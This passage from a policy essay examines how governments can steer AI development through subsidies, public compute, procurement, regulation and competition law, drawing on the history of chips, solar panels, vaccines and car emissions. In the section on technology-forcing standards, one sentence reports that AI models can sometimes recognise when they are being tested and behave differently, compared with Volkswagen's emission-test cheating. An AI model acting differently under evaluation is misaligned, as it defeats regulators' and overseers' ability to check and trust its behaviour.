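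This conclusion is narrower than "industrial policy works". A government may succeed in building up its steel industry when the real market failure was in medicines. And a study of support that arose by accident cannot show how well officials would choose what to support, because officials did not choose that support. Juhász and colleagues make both points themselves.

### Picking losers and capture

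Solyndra, a maker of solar cells that failed, is a famous American example for critics who say governments pick losers. The Energy Department guaranteed its loans, and the government kept supporting the company long after it was clear that it would never be viable. A similar guarantee helped Tesla through a crisis. Juhász and colleagues judge such bets together, as an investor judges a portfolio. At Fundación Chile, a development organisation they cite, profits from four successful projects, including salmon farming, reportedly covered the cost of all the others. A government that only guarantees a loan gets no such profit, which is one argument for taking shares in the companies it supports.

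To ensure that governments don't keep paying for failures, Juhász and colleagues suggest clear benchmarks, close monitoring and rules for withdrawal agreed in advance. Judging failure early is difficult, however, because some of the gains from Korea's programme came only after it had ended. A strict review after three years would have caught Solyndra but might also have ended support for some of Korea's successes. Small first grants, like those Howell studied, reduce the problem because the government loses less on each failure.

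The other classic objection is capture. Companies that depend on public money have a strong incentive to lobby for more of it, whether or not they do anything useful. Even in the modest American small-grant programme, seven companies each submitted more than 50 applications.

Competition among recipients may limit both problems. When many companies receive help, officials don't have to know which is best, and no single company can easily extract concessions by threatening the programme. *Industrial Policy and Competition* (Aghion, Cai and colleagues, 2015) covers all of China's medium and large companies between 1998 and 2007. It found that support raised productivity growth when it went to industries where companies competed hard, or when officials spread it across many companies and favoured younger and more productive ones. According to Juhász and colleagues, this was true of subsidies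 and tax holidays but not of tariffs or cheap loans.

Later Chinese evidence is less encouraging. *Picking Winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2022) examined direct subsidies to publicly listed companies from 2007 to 2018. The money tended to go to less productive companies, whose productivity then grew more slowly. Even subsidies meant for research or better equipment did not help. *Do Government Subsidies Promote Productivity Growth in China?*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre, reports that size best predicted which companies got money, and that these subsidies grew from $4 billion to $29 billion between 2008 and 2018. Subsidised companies employed more people at first and fewer later, and some may have adjusted their numbers to qualify.

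The growth model implies that slow growth among subsidised companies does not prove that the subsidies failed. Officials may have been supporting weak companies to protect jobs, and the comparison is largely descriptive. But money labelled for research should have gone to companies that could use it, and big listed companies are best able to lobby for it. The Chinese results as a whole suggest that a programme open to many young companies will probably do better than one that pays the largest firms.

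### China's public money for AI

China has also used public money to build an AI industry, much of it invested through venture capital funds owned by national and local governments. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) shows that these funds have grown rapidly since 2014 and links this growth to a reform of the country's budget law. Because the funds buy shares in companies, gains from successful investments can cover losses from failed ones.

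*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) compares government and private funds that invest in AI. Government funds spread their money across more of the country and backed companies with weaker early results, but those companies then grew faster than the ones private funds chose. Among AI companies with both kinds of investor, 71 percent received government money first, according to SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*.

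This has several possible explanations. Officials may have spotted talent that private investors had missed, since a local government knows the companies in its own city. A company that starts with little software can also grow quickly in percentage terms. Private investors may follow because they expect government backing to bring contracts and protection, not because they take it as a sign of quality. The Stanford brief states that it is unclear whether the returns justify the investment.

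Money also has not solved China's shortage of AI chips. Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest for AI in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimated that it has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. A government can fund a data center and its power line within a year or two, but building a competitive chip industry takes much longer.

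### The shrinking public share of AI research

The wartime programme could redirect American invention because the government funded a large part of it. The government's share of AI funding is now small. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (*Science*, 2023) found that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021, and that about 70 percent of new AI PhD graduates took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004.

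The American government spent about $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024. Stanford's *AI Index* put private investment in American AI companies at $109 billion in 2024 alone. The private figure includes money for sales staff and offices, but it leaves out what the biggest companies spend from their own profits. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta reported capital spending of around $400 billion in 2025, most of it related to data centres.

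Companies are unlikely to respond to public money in AI as strongly as they did in the defence studies. The estimate of 5 to 6 percent comes from industries and decades in which governments paid for a substantial part of research, and the response is probably smaller where public money is a few percent of the total. If companies did respond as strongly, a 10 percent rise in federal AI research, which would cost $300 million, might draw in billions from them.

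### Public computers for AI

Several governments provide public compute, usually by building or renting large computers and giving researchers time on them. In January 2023 an American task force recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource. A year later the National Science Foundation began a pilot with ten other agencies and 25 private and non-profit partners. Companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft donated some of the computing. The pilot has given many university researchers access to machines they could not have rented, but it is far smaller than what the task force recommended.

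President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the Energy Department to connect its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data and use them to train AI models for research. Its priority fields include nuclear energy, critical materials, biotechnology and semiconductors. The mission clearly steers AI toward chosen problems, though none of those listed concerns workers or care.

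California's CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for research that benefits the public, is still a plan. A 2025 law, SB 53, calls for a consortium to design it and report by 1 January 2027, but those provisions take effect only once the legislature funds them.

By October 2025, the European Union had chosen 19 "AI factories", public supercomputing centres that also offer start-ups and small companies data, training and advice. It has also proposed up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and announced €20 billion to help pay for them. Britain opened Isambard-AI in Bristol in 2025, with 5,448 Nvidia chips, and promised to expand its public AI computing twentyfold by 2030.

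In 2025 the AI company xAI had about 200,000 chips at its first Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, roughly 37 times as many as Isambard-AI. A European gigafactory would have had half as many as Colossus, and companies have since built much larger data centres.

Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer, can supply about 48 million chip-hours a year if it runs without a break. A company training a leading model on 50,000 chips of the same kind for two months would use 72 million chip-hours, equivalent to a year and a half of Isambard-AI's full capacity, and would also run many experiments beforehand. A team adapting an existing model for rural nurses might need 200 chips for three weeks, or about 100,000 chip-hours. Isambard-AI could support more than 450 such projects a year.

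### What public compute can steer

Governments are unlikely to build more computing power than the leading AI companies, but they can decide what runs on the machines they own. In September 2025, for example, two Swiss technical universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released the language model Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, which trained it on its own computer. They published the training data and methods along with the model. About 40 percent of the data is in more than a thousand languages other than English. Apertus is weaker than the leading commercial models, but a hospital or court can inspect how it was made and run it on its own equipment. It also covers languages, such as Romansh, that offer companies very few customers.

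The rules on access matter as much as the size of the computer. If officials give computing time to the applicants with the strongest publication records, most of it will go to a few universities, as Kilgore complained about the wartime contracts. If they give it to any start-up, some will use it to build the same office automation that private investors already fund, so the public will be subsidising the existing direction. To steer AI, an agency has to reserve time for stated goals, and the Air Force results suggest that it should let applicants design the products.

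The terms of use determine who benefits afterwards. An agency could let a company keep its model private, require it to publish its methods, or ask it to charge public hospitals a low price. Strict terms can drive companies away. The Energy Department's rules on ownership lost it companies that had better offers, and a successful AI start-up can rent computers elsewhere. Such terms are easier to impose on universities and small developers, who have few alternatives. With donated computing, the concern is instead that a supplier may give away chips or cloud credits in the hope that researchers will get used to its products.

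Computing power is also not always the scarce resource. A developer could adapt an existing general model into a nurse's guide, but lacks recordings of real examinations, permission to use them, and nurses with time to test and correct the software. Training AI with a human partner costs more than letting it practise alone, so free computing on its own favours AI that learns without people. Acemoglu and colleagues include grants for worthwhile AI projects among their nine proposals. For a project like the nurse's guide, a grant that pays for the nurses' time would probably help more than a share of a supercomputer.

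## Government as buyer and guarantor of markets

A grant for nurses' time can get the ultrasound guide built, but the developer still needs customers. Suppose the guide costs $20 million to develop and rural clinics would spend only $12 million on it. If the health ministry promises to buy another $10 million worth, sales would cover the development cost. If the developer thinks the guide has only an even chance of working, it needs $40 million in sales after a success to break even on average, so the ministry has to promise $28 million.

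This is the market-size effect from Acemoglu's model of invention, with the government enlarging the market. It steers technology only if the ministry specifies what it will buy. An offer of $28 million for "medical AI" would probably attract more automatic scan readers, because companies already know how to sell those.

Governments can create demand in several ways, which differ in who loses money if the product fails.

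| Tool | What the government offers | Who bears the risk of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary procurement | Payment for a product that meets a specification | The supplier if the price is fixed, the government if it reimburses costs |
| Prize | A fixed sum for the first team to reach a goal | The contestants, including those who succeed too late |
| Advance purchase commitment | A promise to buy a product that does not exist yet, on set terms | The developers, because the government pays only if someone succeeds |
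| Adoption subsidy | Part of the cost for users who buy the product | The users and the government, because the seller already has its money |
| Guaranteed price | A fixed payment for each unit of output, often for many years | The producer if its equipment fails, the government or consumers if the market price falls |

With prizes and advance commitments, officials don't have to choose between projects at the start, and the public doesn't pay for failures. But a small company may run out of money before it earns anything, so these tools work best alongside research grants.

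### Chips for missiles and spacecraft

The American companies Texas Instruments and Fairchild developed the first practical integrated circuits, or chips, at the end of the 1950s. Most customers thought chips were too expensive and unproven, but the Defense Department needed light, reliable electronics for its rockets and, as the historian Leslie Berlin put it in a documentary quoted by FedTech (2018), was willing to pay almost anything for them. Chips moved into large-scale production because NASA chose them for the Apollo guidance computer in 1962 and the Air Force soon chose them for its Minuteman II missile. According to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, the Apollo computers used 200,000 chips at $20 to $30 each.

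The economist John Tilton compiled figures for the years that followed:

| Year | Total chip sales | Federal government's share | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | 100 percent | $50.00 |
| 1965 | $79 million | 72 percent | $8.33 |
| 1968 | $312 million | 37 percent | $2.33 |

Estimates of the government's share of early chip purchases are rough. Tilton estimated that the government bought 85 percent of chips in 1964, while the trade magazine Electronics World (1965) put the military's share that year at about 65 percent.

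Large orders lowered the price of chips because chipmakers waste fewer as they gain experience. The armed forces also reported faults in detail and wanted a second company to be able to make each chip, which spread know-how through the industry.

The purchases had less effect on the direction of invention. Each of the armed services had funded its own approach to shrinking electronics, and none of these became the chip that Texas Instruments and Fairchild sold. Telephone and computer companies would probably have wanted chips a few years later anyway. The government mainly sped up the adoption of a design that private companies had already invented.

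The military also lost influence as the civilian market grew. By 1979 it bought only about 10 percent of American semiconductors, and companies designed their products for other customers. In 1980 the Pentagon started a programme of about $1 billion to develop very fast chips for weapons. Intel refused to take part, partly because of the limits on commercial use, and by 1988 only one aircraft was receiving the new chips.

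### Solar panels

Germany's Renewable Energy Act of 2000 guaranteed producers of solar power an above-market price for 20 years. The government lowered the rate for newcomers every few years as costs fell. Electricity customers paid for the scheme through a fee that Grist (2011) put at about 15 percent of their bills. Hal Harvey, an American energy expert quoted in *How Germany helped bring down the cost of PV* (Morris 2016), thought the Germans were really "buying a price decline". Assured demand let equipment makers design machines specifically for solar factories instead of adapting chip-industry machines. From 2007, Chinese cities subsidised solar manufacturers.

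In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) calculated that the cost of solar panels fell from $29.07 per watt of capacity in 1980 to $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars. They broke the cost into parts such as silicon, other materials and labour, estimated how much each improvement had saved, and assigned the savings to broader causes. Research accounted for 59 percent of the savings, larger factories and bulk buying for 22 percent, and experience on the factory floor for 7 percent.

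Policies that enlarge the market encourage factory growth, experience and companies' own research. Kavlak and colleagues could not separate private research from public research, so they assumed that each contributed half of the 59 percent of the fall in panel costs that came from research. They added this share, about 30 percent, to 22 percent for factory growth and 7 percent for experience, and estimated that these policies produced around 60 percent of the fall. If private research had achieved nothing, the figure would be about 30 percent. Both figures are based on the assumption that policy caused all of the industry's growth, although some customers would have bought panels without a subsidy.

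*Demanding Innovation* (Gerarden, 2022) modelled competition among 15 solar panel manufacturers from 2010 to 2015. In the model, without subsidies for buyers, the world would have installed 51 percent less solar capacity with technology improving as it actually did, and 78 percent less after accounting for manufacturers' weaker incentive to innovate. German subsidies led manufacturers to improve their panels, and 86 percent of the additional capacity that resulted from these improvements was outside Germany. A critical Project Syndicate article put the cost to Germany at more than $130 billion. The subsidies were good for the world but a much weaker bargain for German households, because most of the benefit of the innovation went to people who did not pay for it.

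Chinese subsidies also played a large part in making solar panels cheaper. *Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese cities that subsidised solar power with similar cities that did not. Patenting rose by 64 percent in the subsidising cities, and production and exports also grew. Subsidies for production and research did more for local industry than subsidies for installing panels. In the paper's model of the whole country, the subsidies accounted for about half of the fall in panel prices, and each dollar brought Chinese citizens an estimated $1.65 in benefits, excluding environmental benefits. Research subsidies gave the best value in the model, but no city had offered them without production subsidies, so this ranking depends on the model's assumptions.

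These shares cannot be added together because they cover different years and the causes depended on one another. Chinese factories needed foreign customers, and those customers bought more because Chinese panels were cheap.

Together, the subsidies clearly shifted electricity production toward solar power, but they also favoured the established crystalline silicon panel over newer designs. In 2007 thin-film panels, which use less material and can be flexible, had just passed 10 percent of the market, and some analysts expected 25 to 30 percent within five years. ITIF's *The Impact of China's Production Surge on Innovation* (2020) argues that cheap Chinese silicon panels drove many of the companies developing alternatives out of business, though it concedes that those companies' investors may have been wrong about thin film. *The Power of Industrial Policy* (Gentile, Hémous and Marullaz, 2025,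 preliminary draft) also found that companies outside China patented less if they were more exposed to Chinese competition.

A government that pays the same price for any product meeting a broad description will tend to get whichever version is cheapest today. ITIF recommends higher payments or reserved quotas for newer designs, though officials would then have to decide which designs deserve them.

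### A vaccine that was nearly ready

In 2007 the World Health Organization estimated that pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis, killed more than 700,000 children under five each year in developing countries. Companies had little reason to build factories to supply vaccine there because the buyers were poor. They also faced what economists call hold-up: once a company has built a factory, buyers can press it to accept a price that covers little more than the cost of making each dose.

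Five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to an advance market commitment, which GAVI, an international vaccine alliance, launched in 2009. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) describes its terms. A company could win a ten-year contract if it agreed to charge no more than $3.50 a dose. Each company's share of the fund was proportional to the supply it promised. A company that promised 30 million doses a year, 15 percent of the expected need, earned 15 percent of the fund, or $225 million, as a bonus on its early sales. A simple bonus per dose would have let a single supplier collect the whole fund slowly from a small factory.

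GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year in 2010 and later increased their commitments. By 2018 nearly half of the children in the 73 eligible countries had received the vaccine. Kremer and colleagues cite an estimate that the vaccine has saved 700,000 lives.

Critics of using the scheme as a model for invention point out that the vaccine was already well advanced. A version for the strains common in rich countries was on sale, and versions for developing countries were in late trials. Kremer and colleagues themselves call it a "technologically close" target. The scheme may have persuaded companies to build factories, but it provides little evidence on whether a promise to buy can produce something that nobody knows how to make.

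The commitment's effect on supply is also uncertain. Over a similar period, GAVI bought a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea, without such a commitment. Coverage in poor countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine. But a comparison of two diseases is weak evidence, and Kremer and colleagues, who helped design the scheme, acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without it. Reviewers in *Unjournal Evals* also thought the estimates needed further checks.

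Activists objected that $3.50 was more than a dose cost to make. Kremer and colleagues reply that offering too little is worse than offering too much, because children go without the vaccine if companies refuse. By one of their calculations, even a 4 percent risk that companies would refuse $2 would make $3.50 the better offer. But both companies kept supplying when the price fell to $2.90, so at least one would probably have accepted less from the start.

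Kremer and colleagues think commitments to buy inventions that are further from completion could do more good, but politics favours products that are nearly ready, because their makers lobby harder and politicians want results while they are in office. Officials who promised to buy AI for nurses would face the same pressure from companies that already sell automatic scan readers.

### Electronic health records

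In 2009 about one in ten American hospitals kept electronic health records. That year's HITECH Act paid hospitals and doctors to adopt them and later cut payments to those that did not. Within a decade almost every hospital had them. Acemoglu and colleagues cite the law as evidence that public money can shape the technology of a whole sector.

The American program that paid hospitals and doctors to adopt electronic health records is good evidence about the speed of adoption, but the records poorly suited many of the people who had to use them. To qualify for the payments, hospitals had to buy certified software and doctors had to record specified kinds of information. The payments did not depend on how quickly a nurse could enter a temperature or a doctor could find a test result. Software companies therefore competed to satisfy managers who needed to meet the conditions, while clinicians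 had to enter the data. Christine Sinsky and colleagues observed 57 American doctors for a 2016 study in *Annals of Internal Medicine* and found that they spent nearly two hours on records and other desk work for every hour with patients.

The subsidy does not explain all the time doctors spend on records. Paper records also took time, and American doctors write long notes partly to justify insurance claims. But the government could have paid more for systems that shortened the work, and could easily have checked by timing it. Companies now sell hospitals AI that listens to consultations and drafts the notes, so hospitals are paying a second time to reduce the typing.

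### Paying for AI in clinics and schools

Government insurance programmes paid $2.1 trillion of the $4.9 trillion that the United States spent on health in 2023, or 43 percent. Public money covers 92 percent of spending on primary and secondary schools. The government is a small customer for general AI models, as it was for chips by the 1980s, but in health and education it has something like the buying power that the Pentagon and NASA had in the chip market in 1965.

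Reimbursement rules determine which tools a clinic can afford. Suppose a public insurer pays $50 for any scan report, whether a radiologist or software produces it. A hospital that uses a $5 automatic reader keeps $45, so it has a financial reason to replace the radiologist. The insurer could instead pay $5 for an automatic report and $80 for an ultrasound that a nurse performs in a clinic that previously offered none. Developers would then have more reason to build software that guides nurses through the scan.

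Paying for a person to take part can also waste money if software alone gives an equally good result. Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies in which some combinations of people and AI performed better than either alone and others performed worse. An insurer should therefore test the nurse with the guide against the software alone before setting a higher fee.

Tender specifications can favour one kind of tool without naming a product. A request for software that detects fractures with 95 percent accuracy favours tools that read images automatically, while a request for a system that lets a nurse with two weeks' training perform six kinds of examination favours tools that guide the nurse. In a school, a request for hours of tutoring per pupil favours software that works without a teacher, while a request for help finding out which pupils have misunderstood fractions favours a tool for teachers.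 Acemoglu and colleagues prefer competitive prizes to detailed specifications, so that several approaches can compete.

Outcome payments, which a supplier earns only if results improve, are harder to design. Suppose a clinic has ten nurses who each see 20 patients a day, and a new tool lets each of them see 25. The clinic can treat 250 patients a day instead of 200, or it can dismiss two nurses and still treat 200. A contract that pays for patients seen per nurse would reward both results equally, so the ministry would also have to count total patients and nursing posts.

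It would need several other measures:

- patients' health, compared with clinics that have not yet received the tool;
- time that staff spend on records, including at home;
- how often staff overrule the software, and how often they are right;
- pay and staff turnover.

Nurses should not have to enter these figures by hand, because that would repeat the mistake made with the health records. The ministry also has a stake in the result, because dismissing two nurses saves money this year, while the benefits of treating 50 more patients a day may never appear in its budget.

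*Artificial intelligence for public value creation* (Jung and Srinivasa Desikan, 2023) suggests encouraging socially useful AI the way Britain supports renewable power, through contracts that guarantee the producer a price. Electricity can be measured in kilowatt-hours, but public value has no comparable unit. A guaranteed fee for each examination with the nurse's guide would come close to such a contract, but it would also pay clinics to perform unnecessary examinations.

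### Recent government purchases and lock-in

Governments' recent rules for buying AI have mostly dealt with security, politics and control. In April 2025 the White House budget office told American agencies to favour American AI, to make sure they could move their data and models to another supplier, and to bar companies from training commercial models on non-public government data without permission. In July President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. In January 2026 the Defense Department decided that its AI contracts should allow "any lawful use". None of these terms addresses how the tools affect the jobs of the people who use them.

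The rules on moving data address lock-in, which occurs when a customer cannot leave a supplier without great expense. In August 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered American agencies their AI assistants for $1 or less per agency. The danger is that suppliers can raise prices once these offers end. If an agency has spent $3 million training staff and connecting its files to one assistant, and switching would require the same spending again, the supplier can charge up to $3 million more than an equally good rival before the agency would save money by switching.

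*Refreshing the UK's strategic approach to AI*, a policy brief from ai@cam at the University of Cambridge, argues that British public services turn to established technology companies by default. Smaller domestic firms then lack a first large customer to give them the revenue and practical experience they need to grow. Public purchasing can therefore strengthen the companies a government hopes to steer.

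The chip and vaccine programmes both tried to avoid depending on one supplier. A health ministry could follow the armed forces' example and require its software to work with models from at least two companies. This would cost more, because the developer would have to test every change twice. GAVI reserved part of the vaccine fund for later entrants. This may have encouraged the Serum Institute of India to develop a cheaper vaccine, which qualified in 2019, although grants also helped. Kremer and colleagues warn that reserving money weakens the incentive to be first, especially for an invention that is still far off. A ministry that wants the nurse's guide soon may have to accept one supplier at the start and keep the contract short.

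## Regulation, competition law and rights over knowledge

A law binds every company that sells in the country, whereas a purchase contract binds only those that want the government's business. A law can also change what is worth inventing, at little cost to the government's budget.

Suppose a radiologist's report on a scan costs a hospital $50 and an automatic reader produces one for $5. The hospital saves $45 a scan by buying the reader, unless the law changes the calculation:

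- A law can forbid a use. If a doctor must check and sign every report, and checking costs $25, the saving falls to $20. Developers then have a reason to make the doctor's check faster, which nobody would have paid for before.
- A law can set a standard. If software may miss no more than one fracture in a hundred, and no product is that good, the first company to reach the standard gets the whole market.
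- A law can decide who may own or copy something. If the hospital needs its radiologists' consent to train software on their old reports, the reader costs more to build. If rivals may copy the vendor's patented method, the vendor earns less from it and others can build on it.

### A standard no car could meet

By the late 1950s the engineer Eugène Houdry had invented a rudimentary catalytic converter, a device that turns harmful exhaust gases into less harmful ones. American carmakers did not install it. Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s* reports that the government accused them of conspiring for years to keep such technology off the market, and that the antitrust case ended in a settlement. The carmakers had little to gain from cleaner cars because, as Phil Myers, president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, argued in 1970, an individual buyer will not pay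 extra for a car that mainly benefits other people.

California set emission standards in 1966, and carmakers met them by adjusting their engines. The Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 went much further, requiring 1975 cars to emit 90 percent less carbon monoxide and unburned hydrocarbons than 1970 models, and 1976 cars to emit 90 percent less nitrogen oxides than 1971 models. According to National Geographic, Senator Howard Baker, a Tennessee Republican, insisted on cuts faster than existing technology allowed. Congress used a performance standard, which sets the result and leaves the method to companies, rather than a technology standard, which prescribes the device.

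The law let the head of the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), William Ruckelshaus, postpone the 1975 limits once, by a year. Volvo and four American manufacturers applied in 1972, and he refused. A federal appeals court sent the American companies' applications back to him in February 1973, reasoning that a mistaken refusal would do more damage than a mistaken delay. The U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973) reprints his decision that April, which granted the one-year delay but set interim limits, with stricter ones for California.

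| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| Interim limit for 1975, most of the country | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Interim limit for 1975, California | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Original target for 1975 (nitrogen oxides: 1976) | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |

Ruckelshaus thought most models could meet the national limits without a converter, while every new car in California would need one. Californians bought about a tenth of the country's new cars, so companies would learn to mass-produce converters on that share of their output, and a production fault would not stop the whole industry.

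Ford and General Motors adopted converters, with different designs. Honda met the 1975 limits with a new engine instead. In 1977 Congress gave carmakers more time, moving the hydrocarbon target to 1980 and the other two to 1981, and loosened the limit on nitrogen oxides from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile. Even the looser limit was too strict for engine adjustments alone, so by 1981 carmakers had turned to the three-way converter, which treats all three pollutants at once. These systems relied on sensors and electronic controls. The historian Ann Johnson points out in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2016) that nobody in the 1970s expected emission limits to put computers into cars. By 2004 the limit on nitrogen oxides was 0.07 grams per mile, about 98 percent below the 1975 figure.

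Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007), in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, tested whether the law caused the invention. They counted patents on emission controls from 1970 to 1998 and measured how strict the rules were by official estimates of what the required devices would cost. In the early 1970s and early 1990s, when Congress set targets beyond existing technology, stricter rules coincided with more patents from both carmakers and their suppliers. Patenting fell between 1975 and 1981, while the deadlines slipped. The study follows one industry over time, so other events of the 1970s may have played a part. Lee and colleagues also could not tell whether companies had cut other research to pay for their work on emission controls.

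These results can be reconciled with the finding by Aghion and colleagues that emission rules had no clear effect on carmakers' clean patents, because their study did not count converters, which only make petrol cars less dirty, as clean. Ruckelshaus thought that other kinds of engine might prove better in the long run, but nobody could build enough of them by 1975. The short deadline favoured a device that companies could attach to the engines they already made, and probably helped to keep petrol cars dominant.

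Standards can sometimes achieve more than prices. In *How Regulations Can Succeed Where Taxes Do Not*, Glazer and Lave (1994) asked why American fuel-economy standards had improved cars more than higher petrol prices had. They blamed short-sighted buyers and producers, but also noted that a company may sensibly postpone an investment it cannot undo in case petrol prices fall again. A legal deadline removes much of the benefit of waiting.

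### The ozone treaty

In the 1970s scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The largest producer, DuPont, began looking for substitutes, then stopped most of this work around 1980, when further American regulation looked unlikely. DuPont resumed the work in 1986 as governments negotiated limits. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed its members to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and later amendments required rich countries to stop producing them almost entirely by 1996.

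The economist Eugenie Dugoua searched the full text of patents and scientific articles for the names of substitute molecules and compared their frequency with that of other industrial chemicals. After 1987, research on the substitutes rose several-fold relative to research on the other chemicals. This challenges the common view that governments could agree only because industry already had replacements ready. DuPont's stop and restart fits her finding, since the company's research followed its expectations about the law. The EPA reports that the United States phased out the most damaging substances four to six years faster, and 30 percent more cheaply, than officials had predicted in 1990.

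The treaty's target also did not cover effects on the climate. Many of the substitutes companies developed to meet it were hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are strong greenhouse gases, and governments had to agree in 2016 to phase those down as well.

### Whether technology-forcing would work for AI

The car and ozone rules worked because outsiders could measure whether companies met the target, and the companies mostly believed the penalty would be enforced and were able to invent a solution. AI companies easily meet the last condition.

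Setting the target is the hardest part. Inspectors can measure a car's emissions in grams per mile, and they can measure some things about AI too. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised software that guides nurses through an ultrasound examination of the heart. In the supporting trial, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience scanned 240 patients, and in about 99 percent of them the images were good enough to judge the size and pumping of the heart's main chamber. A regulator could base a standard on a figure like that, but not on whether software "raises the value of nurses' skills", because the same software can do so in one hospital and not in another.

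Tests can also be cheated. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that its diesel cars contained software that recognised the official emission test and cleaned the exhaust only during the test. Powell and Jung note that AI models can sometimes identify when they are being tested and behave differently. AI also improves so quickly that a fixed standard may be too hard to meet in January and trivial by December. Engineers had a similar argument about car emissions in 1969 and 1970. Charles Heinen, Chrysler's director of emission control, wanted fixed limits and thought the industry had already done enough, while Myers wanted limits that tightened whenever the technology improved. Congress chose fixed limits and lowered them several times.

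The penalty for a car that broke the 1970 rules was up to $10,000, more than most new cars cost, but companies could still doubt that a government would shut down the car industry. Gerard and Lave (2005), as summarised on the web page *Regulator credibility*, suggest that Chrysler may have held back on research for this reason, while Ford and General Motors invested heavily. The repeated delays partly justified Chrysler's doubt. A small country that depends on foreign AI models can hardly threaten to ban them, but the European Union or the United States can. Johnson adds that predictability matters as much as severity, and that some companies in the 1970s pressed the government to settle the rules because they feared uncertainty more than strict rules.

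In narrow areas, regulators could therefore set standards that existing AI cannot yet meet, provided they can test the result and users cannot easily judge it themselves. One example is the accuracy of a diagnostic tool when a nurse uses it. Such standards are a poor way to get pro-worker AI in general.

### When rules discourage invention

The strongest evidence that regulation can deter invention comes from France, where a company that reaches 50 employees takes on new legal duties, including profit-sharing and a works council. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen, 2023) uses tax and patent records to study companies around that threshold. Larger companies are generally more likely to patent, but the share that do so dips sharply just below 50 employees. When their foreign markets suddenly grew, most companies invented more, but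 those just under the threshold responded much less, presumably because growth would have brought the new duties.

They then fitted a model of the whole economy to these patterns, in which the duties act like a tax on profits of roughly 2.5 percent and reduce innovation by between 5 and 6 percent. Most of the loss comes from companies of every size above the threshold, which invest less in research because the duties reduce what a successful invention will earn them. The loss falls on small improvements rather than major ones, because only a big invention justifies the expense of growing past 50 employees. The inventions that remain tend to save labour. Hicks predicted this response, and it suggests that such duties could work against pro-worker AI.

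Software gives a second example. Rebecca Janßen and three co-authors studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store around the time GDPR, Europe's data protection regulation, took effect in 2018. About a third of the apps left the market, and the number of new apps halved in the following quarters. Many of the lost apps had few users, but nobody can know in advance which new apps will succeed, so halving the number of new apps also loses some successes.

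The French duties and GDPR raise companies' costs without creating demand for a particular invention. The Clean Air Act also raised costs, but it gave every carmaker a reason to buy catalytic converters. If a converter cost $200 and Americans bought ten million new cars a year, the law created a market worth $2 billion a year for a product that buyers had not wanted. An AI rule that only requires companies to file more documents resembles the French duties, and it is hardest on small companies because a compliance lawyer costs a start-up about as much as it costs Google.

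### The AT&T decree

In 1949 the US Justice Department sued AT&T, whose Bell System ran most of the country's telephone network and made nearly all of its equipment. AT&T also owned Bell Laboratories, where scientists had invented the transistor two years earlier. The department wanted to separate the equipment business from the rest of the company, but in January 1956 it agreed to a settlement that let AT&T keep its factories. In return, AT&T had to license its existing patents free of charge and stay out of businesses other than telephones.

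*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Martin Watzinger and three co-authors, 2020) examines how other inventors used the 7,820 patents affected. More than half of the patents had their main use outside telephones, partly because of Bell's war research. The paper compares each patent with others from the same year and technical field that other inventors had cited equally often before the decree, so that a later difference would probably be due to the free licence. After the decree, other companies cited Bell's patents about 17 percent more than the matched ones. Young and small companies accounted for most of the increase.

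The increase occurred only outside telecommunications. Bell still bought its equipment from its own factory, so a start-up that improved a telephone exchange had no customer, however cheaply it could use the patents. When the government broke up the Bell System in the 1980s, patenting in telecommunications increased, mainly among companies that had not been part of the system. The two episodes suggest that access to knowledge helps newcomers only where they can also sell what they make.

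### Competition policy and the direction of AI

Start-ups tend to follow the choices of the dominant AI companies whose technology they build on. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that when those companies profit from automation and from advertising based on personal data, start-ups have little reason to develop anything else. They propose stricter review of mergers and action against predatory pricing, which means selling below cost to drive out rivals. Powell and Jung want governments to go beyond enforcing existing law and require big companies to make their products work properly with other firms' products.

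Evidence from the drug industry suggests that mergers can stop the development of new inventions. Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma found that companies were less likely to continue developing an acquired drug if they already sold a competing one. They estimated that 5 to 7 percent of the acquisitions in their data served to eliminate a future rival. No comparable estimate exists for AI tools.

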